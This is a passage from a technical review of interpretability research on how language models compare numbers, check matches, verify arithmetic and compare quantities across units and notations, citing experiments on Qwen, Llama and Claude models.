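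At the second number, the model compares the first two as before. At the third number, attention heads 14 and 18 in layer 14 bring in the first and second numbers, each along its own direction, and the model adds them to the third. Neurons in layers 14 and 15 again compare the numbers locally and combine the results into a flag.

With three numbers, one flat boundary is no longer enough to tell whether the third is the largest. The third number is not the largest in (80, 10, 50) or (10, 80, 50), but it is the largest in their midpoint, (45, 45, 50). No flat boundary can put the first two lists on one side and their midpoint on the other. The same is true on a logarithmic scale, where the midpoint is about (28, 28, 50). The model therefore needs to combine at least two comparisons. This may be another reason for the local neurons in the two-number task, because if the same neurons are also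 used for longer lists, they have to do more than apply one flat boundary.

Changing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answer was harder with three numbers, so Hindupur and colleagues mostly measured how far each patch moved the logits toward the intended answer. At the third number, patching the first or third number's direction had a clear effect, but patching the second number's had little. The flags may explain why. Suppose the original list is 50, 90, 70 and the patch goes into a run on 50, 20, 70. Patching in the 90 at the third position can turn off the flag there, but the flag at the second position still indicates that 20 is smaller than 50, so the patch shouldn't make the model choose the second number.

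Patching the flags themselves also changed the logits. By layer 20, two principal components of the state at the prompt's final token encode the position of the largest number, and patching these had as much effect as patching the whole state. Attention head 27 in that layer attends mainly to the largest number. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model may check the flags from last to first and stop at the first 1 it finds, but they haven't worked out how the head would do this.

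They also tested lists of up to 20 numbers and found that the model does very well on them. It isn't clear that the same method works for lists that long. If the model gave every earlier number its own direction, the last position in a list of 20 would need 20 directions. Storing only the largest value so far would take less space, but the researchers found no sign of this in the three-number task. When the third number isn't the largest, its flag doesn't show which of the first two is.

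Attention can also find a maximum without flags. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined a small transformer trained to output the largest number in a list. Its attention head gives larger numbers higher scores and copies whatever it attends to. On average, raising a number by one raises its score by 1.24, so the softmax gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. The softmax makes the comparison in this model, whereas in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the flags in layer 15 already contain enough information to identify the largest number before head 27 attends to it.

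## Checking whether two things match

A greater-than test and a match test respond differently to the margin $m$. Greater-than needs a step, which stays high however far $m$ rises above zero. A match test needs a peak at $m = 0$ that falls away on both sides. For whole numbers, three ReLU neurons can produce this peak:

$$\text{ReLU}(m+1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(m) + \text{ReLU}(m-1)$$

Comparing 7 with 7 gives 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, and comparing 9 with 7 gives 3 − 4 + 1 = 0.

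An attention head can produce a similar peak with a single dot product. If all the vectors have the same length, the dot product of a query and a key is highest when they point in the same direction. The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku use this kind of peak, but theirs occurs when the two quantities differ by a nonzero amount. A dot product can also match things that have no order, such as names or colors.

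### Three items in three boxes

Suppose a text describes three boxes, one holding jam, one a hat and one a pen, and ends with the question "Where is the jam?" Let the vectors for jam, hat and pen be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the query carries the vector for jam and each box's key carries the vector for its contents, the box with the jam scores 1 and the other two score 0.

With only two dimensions, the three vectors can't all be at right angles. Suppose jam is (1, 0), hat is (0, 1) and pen is (0.8, 0.6). The pen's box now gets a score of 0.8. If the head multiplies the scores by 8 before the softmax, the attention is:

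| Contents of box | Orthogonal vectors | Overlapping vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Jam | 99.9% | 83% |
| Hat | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Pen | under 0.1% | 17% |

The overlap causes a larger error if the text never mentions jam. The softmax must still distribute all of the attention, so the pen's box gets 99.8% of it. Multiplying the scores by more than 8 would make this false match stronger. The head needs another token to attend to when nothing matches, such as the first token of the text. If that token has a score of 0.9 and the multiplier is 30, the jam's box gets 95% of the attention when the text mentions jam, and the first token gets 95% when it doesn't.

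With three items, the network could avoid the problem by spacing the vectors 120 degrees apart. But as more items share the same dimensions, some overlap becomes unavoidable. For $N$ vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, with $N > d$, the largest overlap (ignoring its sign) is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}}$$

For 32 items in 12 dimensions, this is 0.23.

### Counting by matching

In *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) studied matching in one-layer transformers trained to report how often each item in a sequence occurs. For A, B, D, D, B, B, the right output is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. In what they call relation-based counting, the model takes the dot product of each token's vector with every vector in the sequence, which gives 1 for the same item and 0 for a different one. Adding up the results gives the count.

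The softmax makes it hard to count matches, because the attention weights add up to one however many matches there are. An extra token at the start of the sequence solves this. Its vector is the sum of all the item vectors, so its dot product with every item is 1. When the model processes a B in the example, the start token and the three Bs all have a score of 1. If the softmax is sharp enough to give the other tokens almost no attention, the start token gets a quarter of the attention. It gets a third for a D and half for an A, so the count can be calculated from its share.

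One trained model with a start token reached 99.9% accuracy on sequences of ten tokens drawn from 32 items, with only two neurons in its feed-forward part. Unlike in the construction, its tokens attended less to copies of the same item than to other items, but their attention to the start token still varied with the count. Models with a softmax but no start token needed at least 32 neurons to do well. Behrens and colleagues explain that these models use inventory-based counting, in which the feed-forward part stores the vector of every possible item.

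The softmax also helps by making partial overlaps negligible next to a full match. The researchers calculate that, in a model with a start token and a single neuron, eight dimensions are enough for 32 items with a softmax, compared with 30 without one. These models are much simpler than language models and have no information about token order.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

In a language model, one attention score can combine several matches. The method that Kamath and colleagues applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, query-key attribution, separates them. Let $a_i$ be the activation of feature $i$ at the query token and $f_i$ its direction, and let $b_j$ and $g_j$ be the same for feature $j$ at the key token. Apart from the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$, the score is

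$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_j + \text{other terms}$$

The other terms involve constants and the part of each vector that the features don't reproduce. Researchers can then rank the pairs by how much they contribute.

For example, the model completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue" when "Aunt Mary Sue" appears earlier in the text. Two kinds of feature pairs raise the attention to the earlier "Sue". In one, features for "Mary" at the query match features for the token after "Mary" at the key. In the other, features for the name of an aunt or uncle appear at both the query and the key. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contribute little, so the score behaves like the sum of two separate match tests. If each match added 3 to the score, a token that passed both would get $e^3$, or about 20, times as much attention as a token that passed only one.

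Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, separated matches in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without a sparse dictionary. They averaged the products of query and key vectors over pairs that match in some respect, then subtracted the average over pairs that don't:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

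If everything else stays the same, the difference isolates the dimensions in which the head tests for that match. Using prompts like the one about jam, with nine items in nine boxes, the researchers found that some heads match both the item, usually in nine or ten dimensions, and its place in the list, usually in two or three.

To test this, they swapped the coordinates of the right box's key and a wrong box's key in these dimensions. Swapping either the item or the place moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random dimensions had a negligible effect. In one example, a head also gave part of its score to one wrong box because of its place and to another because of its item. The softmax can make such errors hard to see in the final attention weights. One limitation of the method is that researchers must decide what kind of match to look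 for before they start.

### "Correct answer" features in multiple choice

Kamath and colleagues used query-key attribution to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question. They asked the model when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. A few heads attend from the end of the prompt to the tokens for option B and copy the letter. "Correct answer" features are active at those tokens and raise the attention score, partly through a constant term at the query that gives these heads a general tendency to attend to correct answers. The score rises further when features at the query indicate that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question.

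The researchers tested this account by changing the "correct answer" features at the keys. They first suppressed these features on option B, then also added them to option A or C. The model's answer changed, which is good evidence that these features guide the choice.

However, this match is between a request for an answer and a label that marks one option as correct, so the model must already have worked out that 1945 fits the question. The attribution graph suggests that the label comes from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but how the model combines them is unclear because the dictionary could not reproduce part of the activations.

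A follow-up, *HeadVis* (2026), suggests that this mechanism has uses besides selecting answers. Luger, Kamath and colleagues examined one of the heads on ordinary text, and none of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. The head also seems to match other labels for relevant content with features indicating that the model is about to repeat such content. The "correct answer" feature is nearly orthogonal to these other labels in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix brings them close together. This overlap can be useful because it lets the head treat different labels as equivalent. The researchers think the head probably has a single general function, but they checked only a handful of examples.

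### Concordance and discordance heads

When Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, it matches the color to the fruit in attention. The answer depends on two kinds of heads that attend from the color to the fruit. Concordance heads respond when the color and fruit match, and discordance heads respond when they clash. The pairing of banana and yellow features raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while replacing yellow with red does the opposite. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

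Concordance and discordance heads both read features at the word "banana". Concordance heads then activate a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes", while discordance heads activate a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No".

To test this, the researchers kept the prompt about a yellow banana but changed only the queries of these heads, suppressing a yellow feature and adding a red one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of even one head could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" with concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" with discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single clear mismatch is enough to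 reject it.

The two kinds of heads differ in whether a match raises or lowers the attention score. Let $W = W_Q^\top W_K$. If the same vector $x$ is present at both tokens, the score is $x^\top W x$. A match gets the highest score when $W$ is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1, and the lowest when $W$ is minus the identity. With minus the identity, the scores in the example with the three boxes would be −1, 0 and 0, and the head would divide its attention between the hat and the pen. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the eigenvalues of $W$ tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads.

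Luger and colleagues found another head in the same model that responds to mismatches. They wrote 185 sentences, each saying that five cities are in one country when one is not. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country more strongly to the foreign city than to any other city. The average cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities was −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text, and they believe detecting mismatches is only part of what the head does.

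Some heads may also test whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. In *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025) took the dot product of the key at the end of the conclusion with the query at the word "true" and with the query at "false", and chose the word that scored higher. When they picked the best head for each type of puzzle, its choices were more accurate on that type than the model's own answers. But one head in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was right 71–80% of the time on a second set of puzzles and only 24–45% on a third, where guessing gives 50%. A head that tested validity in general should not do worse than chance. Tulchinskii and colleagues also didn't change these scores to see whether the model uses them.

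### Checking arithmetic without redoing it

Concordance and discordance heads also respond to arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepts 18 + 5 = 23 and rejects 18 + 6 = 23. Kamath and colleagues found that features at "23" for numbers separated by an interval of 5 interact with the features for "5" or "6". These interactions favor the concordance heads for "5" and the discordance heads for "6". Again, they saw no clear sign that the model adds the numbers and then compares the total with 23.

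Checking a single property like this can miss errors. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) show that it can fail badly in four small models. They gave the models short word problems with worked solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." In some versions only one number was wrong, such as 16 in the equation and 13 in the answer. In others both were 16, so the solution was consistent but wrong.

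The table shows how often each model both rejected the wrong solution in a pair and accepted the correct one. In the first column, the wrong solution's only error was the result of the equation.

| Model | One wrong number | Same wrong number twice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

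All four models gave the right sum every time they had to complete the equation themselves, so an inability to add 5 and 8 doesn't explain their trouble with repeated errors.

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the problem to what they call consistency heads, mostly in the lower and middle layers. These heads attend from the digits of the final answer to the digits of the equation's result when the digits match. Other heads respond when the digits differ. All of these numbers were between 10 and 19, so their first digits always matched and only the second digits could reveal an error. When both numbers are 16, the second digits also match, so the solution passes the check.

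The researchers then ran the models on solutions with a repeated error and replaced the attention patterns of two to six consistency heads with patterns from a solution with one wrong number. All four models became significantly better at rejecting the repeated errors. This shows that the heads can control the verdict. The result is weaker evidence of how much the heads normally contribute, because the researchers also multiplied the copied attention by more than three.

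The models can compute the correct sum but don't use it, possibly because it becomes available too late. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, linear probes could read the sum from the residual stream only in the higher layers, after the consistency heads had compared the digits. Adding the residual stream from layer 22 to layer 1 raised accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 percentage points. The same kind of intervention helped Llama 3.2 3B Instruct much less.

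The other models only partly fit this explanation. Probes could read the sum moderately well in the middle layers of both Phi-3 Mini, which was the best at catching repeated errors, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which was the worst. Evidently, a model must also compare the sum with the stated result, even when the sum is available early enough. The experiments covered only sums of two single-digit numbers, so we can't infer from them how larger models check longer calculations.

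### Checking a result against a target

A match test should work better when the right value is already in the text. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To reach 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model tries combinations such as 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 and marks each one as wrong, until it finds 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 and writes "this works".

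Of the model's 576 attention heads, 33 devote at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model reaches a correct result. With these heads disabled on 300 problems that it had originally solved and verified, the model almost always failed to verify its correct solutions and kept trying other combinations. Disabling only three of the heads, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect.

These heads affect gated neurons in later layers whose outputs promote words such as "success" and "correct". Disabling the three heads made most of the strongest of these neurons nearly inactive or negative. Disabling 50 such neurons in each layer of the second half of the model had a weaker effect than disabling the heads, and on average the model still predicted "this works", so the neurons carry only part of the result.

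It is less clear that the match happens in the attention scores. The researchers chose the 33 heads by their attention on correct attempts. If the heads attend to the target only when the current result equals it, their attention scores perform the comparison. If they attend to it regardless, they may just copy it for later neurons to compare, like the head that copies the first number in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Disabling the heads would stop the model from verifying its answer in either case, but comparing their attention on correct and incorrect attempts would help distinguish the two.

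The three heads are also not a complete circuit. Other ways of ranking the 33 heads produced different subsets that also stopped verification when disabled, most with between 8 and 17 heads. Disabling the three heads was less effective in the original Qwen2.5-3B, before reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues suggest that training strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

Verification was harder to disable in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a more general reasoning model. After the researchers disabled 351 of its 1,920 heads, the model usually began by rejecting the correct solution, but it often corrected itself a moment later. A reasoning model can repeat a check in the text it generates, so blocking the first match test doesn't necessarily change its final answer.

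## Errors near ties, across units and across notations

Errors can be more informative than correct answers about how a model compares two quantities, because many mechanisms would produce the same correct answers. Suppose a model has to choose the longer of 110 cm and 1.2 m. If it puts both lengths on a common scale imprecisely, it should make mistakes in both directions whenever the lengths are close. If it relies partly on which number is larger and which unit is larger, its mistakes should depend on the particular numbers and units.

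Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares every pair of two-digit numbers correctly, so researchers have studied errors using harder questions, which compare quantities in different units or numbers in different notations.

### The distance effect

People take longer to choose the larger of two digits when the digits are close in value, which psychologists call the distance effect. In language models, the usual equivalent is that accuracy falls as the difference between the two quantities shrinks.

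Early evidence for a distance effect, in which closer quantities are harder to compare, was indirect. *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (Shah, Marupudi and colleagues, 2023) found that the similarity between models' embeddings of different numbers follows a human-like pattern, but similar embeddings don't necessarily lead to errors. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found a distance effect when GPT-3 compared the sizes of animals, but not when it compared the order of months or letters. When GPT-3 compared two numbers, it gave its answer too high a probability for any effect to appear.

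The simplest explanation of the distance effect is noise in the encoded quantities. The encoded value may be too high or too low by an amount that depends on the digits, the wording or anything else in the residual stream. This noise need not be random, since the same prompt normally produces the same activations.

Suppose the encoded first number has a typical error (standard deviation) of 3 and the second a typical error of 4. If the errors are independent, the margin has a typical error of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. A comparison step that subtracts the encoded numbers perfectly will still give the wrong answer whenever this error outweighs the true difference. For Gaussian noise, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, give the probability of a correct answer as

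$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $d$ is the true difference, $\sigma$ is the typical error of the margin, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With $\sigma = 5$, accuracy is 58% for a difference of 1, 84% for 5 and 98% for 10. The results would be the same if the first number were exact and the second had a typical error of 5. A distance effect therefore doesn't show which quantity is noisy, or that anything is wrong with the comparison itself.

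If the model encodes numbers logarithmically, $d$ is the difference between their logarithms, so accuracy depends on their ratio. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli tested this with pairs such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 75% when one number was 5% larger than the other to 89% when it was three times as large. The ratio also predicted the errors of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the absolute difference predicted those of Mistral 7B Instruct better. When both numbers were written in digits, the Llama and Qwen models were right 99.9% of the time, while Mistral 7B Instruct scored 50% because it chose by position.

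Some comparisons become harder as the items get further apart. Russin and colleagues tested 22 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Some questions required knowledge from training, such as which of two countries has more people. Others gave the heights of unfamiliar people only as a chain of comparisons, such as "Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen." In 15 of the 18 models in this analysis, accuracy rose with the distance between the two items for familiar facts and fell with distance for the chains. Items further apart in a chain take more steps to connect, which gives the model more chances to fail. Accuracy that rises with distance therefore suggests that a model is using magnitudes it has already encoded, not working out the order step by step.

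### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied comparisons in which the larger number can belong to the smaller quantity. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the sizes of their units, the margin is

$$m = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with base-10 logarithms and sizes in meters, this gives

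$$m = (2.04 - 0.08) + (-2 - 0) \approx -0.04$$

The number difference of about +1.96 favors 110 cm, and the unit difference of −2 favors 1.2 m. They nearly cancel, leaving a small negative margin, so 1.2 m is longer.

The researchers tested seven open models. Five were base models, which have no instruction tuning: Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. The other two were instruction-tuned versions of the two smaller Qwen3 models. The questions covered length and mass in metric and imperial units, with numbers from 0.001 to just under 10,000. The models had to answer immediately.

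Accuracy fell near ties in all seven models. The figures below give the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base, which Sasaki and colleagues examined most closely. Where a range is given, one end is the accuracy when the first quantity was larger, and the other is the accuracy when the second was larger.

| Size of the margin | Ratio of the quantities | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 1–1.6 | 75–79% |
| 0.2–0.5 | 1.6–3.2 | 87–88% |
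| 0.5–1 | 3.2–10 | 92–93% |
| 1–2 | 10–100 | 100% |

A perfect comparator with one fixed level of Gaussian noise would not produce these figures. If the noise were large enough to explain the 77% average in the first row, the model should get about 99% right in the second, so it makes more errors farther from the tie than fixed noise predicts. This could be because some pairs of units produce much more noise than others, or because the model doesn't base its answer on the true margin alone.

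### Predicting the model's preference

To compare these possibilities, Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other. They measured this preference as the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. They then fitted linear regressions, each using a different set of features, to 20,000 comparisons and tested their predictions on 5,000 others.

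One regression used the true margin. Another used the two quantities on a common scale, which the model would have if it converted the units before comparing. A third used only the signs of the number and unit differences, that is, which number and which unit is larger. The table gives the R² for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Near ties are cases with a margin of size at most 0.2.

| Features | All examples | Near ties |
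|---|---|---|
| Signs of the number and unit differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Exact number and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| True margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

The true margin predicts the preference fairly well overall but hardly at all near ties, where the two signs still account for 76% of the variation. These signs usually can't identify the longer length in a near tie. Metric units of length differ by a factor of at least ten, so two lengths in different units can be nearly equal only if the smaller unit has the larger number. For example, 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m and 130 cm is longer, but the signs are the same in both comparisons because the length in centimeters has the larger number and the smaller unit each time.

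However, the contrast between 0.763 and 0.022 exaggerates the difference. A perfect comparator could switch its preference abruptly at a margin of zero, and a straight line fitted to all the examples would miss that step. Replacing the linear regressions with small neural networks gives a fairer comparison, which still favors the separate number and unit differences. Their R² near ties was 0.736, compared with 0.359 for the quantities on a common scale and 0.356 for the true margin.

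The signs may explain mainly the near ties in which both lengths have the same unit. In those cases, the sign of the number difference gives the right answer, and the model may have a strong preference. The two signs could then give a high R² across all the near ties even if the model's preferences were weak and irregular when the units differed. Reporting the near ties with different units separately would settle this.

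The two signs alone also predict poorly for lengths that mix metric and imperial units, where their R² near ties was −0.060, worse than always predicting the average. Adding the rough sizes of the differences raised R² to 0.303, and a much broader set of cues reached 0.636. This makes sense for a pair such as yards and meters, where knowing that a meter is longer doesn't help much without knowing that it is only about 9% longer.

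### A bag of heuristics

Sasaki and colleagues interpret these results as a "bag of heuristics", a term from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). A heuristic here is a partial cue that often helps but can give the wrong answer on its own. The model adds up several such cues, and the total determines its answer.

Nikankin and colleagues found this kind of mechanism for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. On prompts such as "226 − 68 =", one MLP neuron in Llama 3 8B responds when the result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns in the inputs or the result. Each of these neurons raises the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the most likely answer. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for accurate arithmetic.

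A comparison can work in a similar way. Suppose a model gives 1 point to the quantity with the larger number and 1.5 points to the one with the larger unit. For 110 cm against 1.2 m, it correctly chooses 1.2 m by half a point. For 130 cm against 1.2 m, the scores don't change, so it wrongly chooses 1.2 m again. It would make the same mistake for any number of centimeters from 121 up, including 900. More cues, such as whether one number is over 200 times the other, could correct the error for 900 cm but would leave the one for 130 cm, which is closer to a tie.

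Partial cues make the errors systematic. When a model that relies on them compares 110 cm and 130 cm with 1.2 m, it can consistently get one right and the other wrong. Unbiased noise alone would make the model about equally likely to misjudge either length.

A well-known error with decimals may have a similar cause. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that rank 9.11 above 9.9. It attributes the mistake to tokenization, which often leaves "11" and "9" as the final tokens, and comparing these gives the wrong answer. Such a comparison would work for whole numbers and for decimals with the same number of digits after the point.

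Sasaki and colleagues use the term more loosely than Nikankin and colleagues do. Sasaki and colleagues define their cues from the structure of the question and don't identify neurons that carry them. Their regressions show that a weighted sum of cues predicts the model's preferences, but the model could compute those preferences in another way.

### Changing the number and unit differences

Interventions give more direct evidence about the mechanism. Sasaki and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for one subspace that carries the number difference and another that carries the unit difference. They then replaced the activations in each subspace with those from a different prompt.

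For example, the number difference could be 2, taken from "300 cm or 3 cm", and the unit difference could be −3, taken from "5 mm or 8 m". The sum is −1, so the model should now choose the second quantity in its current prompt. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, where the model has processed both quantities.

The researchers also searched for subspaces that fit other accounts, using the same pairs of prompts and intended answers for each to make the comparison fair. The table shows how often interventions produced the intended answer in Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over layers 18, 20 and 22. Chance is 50%.

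| What the subspaces should carry | Intended answer |
|---|---|
| Number difference and unit difference | 89.1% |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 80.8% |
| Number difference and the size of each unit | 80.5% |
| Both numbers and both unit sizes, separately | 77.7% |

Random subspaces gave results near chance, as did swapping the sources used for the number and unit differences. The other base models and the instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B mostly showed the same ordering.

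This is reasonable evidence that these models compare numbers with numbers and units with units before combining the results. It is weaker evidence that they use heuristics, because the researchers calculated the intended answer by adding the full number difference to the full unit difference, which gives the true margin. A model that did this exactly would pass the test and make no errors. Interventions on common-scale quantities also worked about 81% of the time, so the models may represent those as well. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that a model could use both exact computation and heuristics.

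### Knowing the larger number without giving it

When two numbers are written in different notations, a probe can recover much more about which is larger than the model expresses in its answers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner gave seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters one worked example each, then tested them on 1,600 pairs with questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They also fine-tuned the models, either on the answers alone or with an added objective that made the larger number easier for a linear probe to read.

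| Model | Probe | Model's answer | After fine-tuning | With probe objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
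| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

Yuchi, Du and Eisner trained probes on the original models' activations at the end of the question. When probes estimated the size of each number separately, comparing the two estimates was no better than chance for numbers within about 15% of each other. For four of the seven models, a probe trained directly on which number was larger did much better on close pairs. Those models have probably already compared the numbers by the end of the question, even though they don't give the result.

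Part of the gap arises because the probes learned from 8,000 pairs, while the models saw one example. Fine-tuning the models on the same 8,000 pairs raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, not far below the probes' average of 96.4%. The fine-tuning changed only the attention heads' query and value matrices, so much of the improvement may come from better routing of information the models already had. The probe objective raised the average further, to 94.8%, although Llama 3.1 8B Instruct became slightly worse.

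Some errors also had little to do with magnitude. Llama 2 7B always chose the number in the same position as the correct answer in the worked example, and its answers switched when the researchers reversed the order in the example. With up to five examples, all the models improved, but the seven open ones were still near chance when the numbers were within about 7% of each other. A distance effect therefore remained after extra examples had helped the models follow the format.

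### Does the information arrive too late?

Yuchi, Du and Eisner suggest that information about magnitude becomes available in layers too late for the model to use it in its answer. The best probes for numbers in scientific notation were near the top of the network. Across the seven models, answers were also more accurate when probes worked better in the first three layers, though those early probes were still poor.

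That correlation covers only seven models, which differ in many other ways. Fine-tuning with the probe objective doesn't test the timing directly either, because the researchers applied the objective about 90% of the way through the layers. Training could have improved earlier representations or changed how later layers used them. Moving the late information to an earlier layer during a single run would be a better test. Bertolazzi and colleagues did this to help Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct detect wrong sums.

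Cacioli found that pushing layer 5 activations in Llama 3 8B Instruct along a magnitude direction changed the model's answer about four times as much as pushing them in random directions. In layer 23, where distances between activations followed the numbers' magnitudes most closely, the ratio was only 1.2. This shows that an orderly late representation can have little influence on a comparison. But the model answered 79% of these questions correctly, so it may have used the information before layer 23, and the result doesn't show that late information causes its errors. The direction is also uncertain, because Cacioli fitted it to only 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

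### Noisy inputs or partial cues?

Several results suggest that the comparison step works well and that errors come from its inputs. The models that Yuchi, Du and Eisner tested made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. The pathway that Hindupur and colleagues traced in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two-digit numbers reliably. The visual illusions in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that a mistaken character count can make an otherwise accurate comparison give the wrong result. However, these results don't show that models use the same comparison step when units differ.

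When the quantities are in different units, the evidence suggests that models compare them using partial cues. Qwen3-4B-Base makes more errors far from a tie than one fixed level of noise would explain. Near ties, the differences in number and unit predict its preferences much better than the quantities converted to a common scale do. Cacioli also found that in Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, activations for the same magnitude in two units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less similar than activations for different magnitudes in one unit. Both models performed at chance when comparing durations or distances in mixed units.

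When the numbers are in different notations, noisy or poorly routed inputs seem the more likely cause of errors, because probes recover the larger number well and fine-tuning fixes most of them. Both explanations can also be true, since adding several rough cues produces an approximate margin, which a later step could compare with zero perfectly.

An experiment could separate noise from partial cues by keeping the ratio of two quantities fixed and changing only the units and which quantity is larger. For example, 110 cm and 1.2 m are about as close as 131 cm and 1.2 m, but 1.2 m is larger only in the first pair. If errors come from equal, unbiased noise, accuracy should be similar on both pairs. If they come from partial cues, the model should favor the same side in both, so its accuracy should differ.

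### Larger models and models that reason

These error rates come mostly from small models that had to answer immediately, and they don't show what current systems can do. On the same mixed-notation questions, GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time and GPT-4.1 mini 92%, and both are now well behind the best models. Even when given several examples, their accuracy fell to 75–85% when the numbers were within about 7% of each other.

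Written reasoning can avoid the difficulty. Sasaki and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model, to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm. It converted the first length to 45.97 mm, which left only the numbers to compare, and correctly chose the second. The researchers give such outputs as illustrations and don't report how often the model succeeds.

Reasoning also makes exact arithmetic much more accurate. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8% of difficult multiplications right with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning.

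A model may also use different components when it reasons from comparisons in the prompt than when it answers from memory. In Qwen3-32B, Russin and colleagues erased the direction that encodes how US states rank by population. The model became less accurate when it answered from memory, but not when it reasoned from comparisons in the prompt. Disabling 32 attention heads that read those comparisons made the reasoned answers less accurate and had little effect on answers from memory.

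## Whether the same geometry recurs across tasks and models

Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the end of a line by aligning two curves inside an attention score, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two numbers by adding them along two straight directions. If most comparisons followed one of these patterns, researchers could look for that pattern in models they had never studied.

The hope that the same geometry recurs across tasks and models combines three claims: that ordered quantities have similar shapes in activation space, that heads and MLPs transform those shapes in similar ways, and that the same heads and MLPs perform these transformations for different tasks. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

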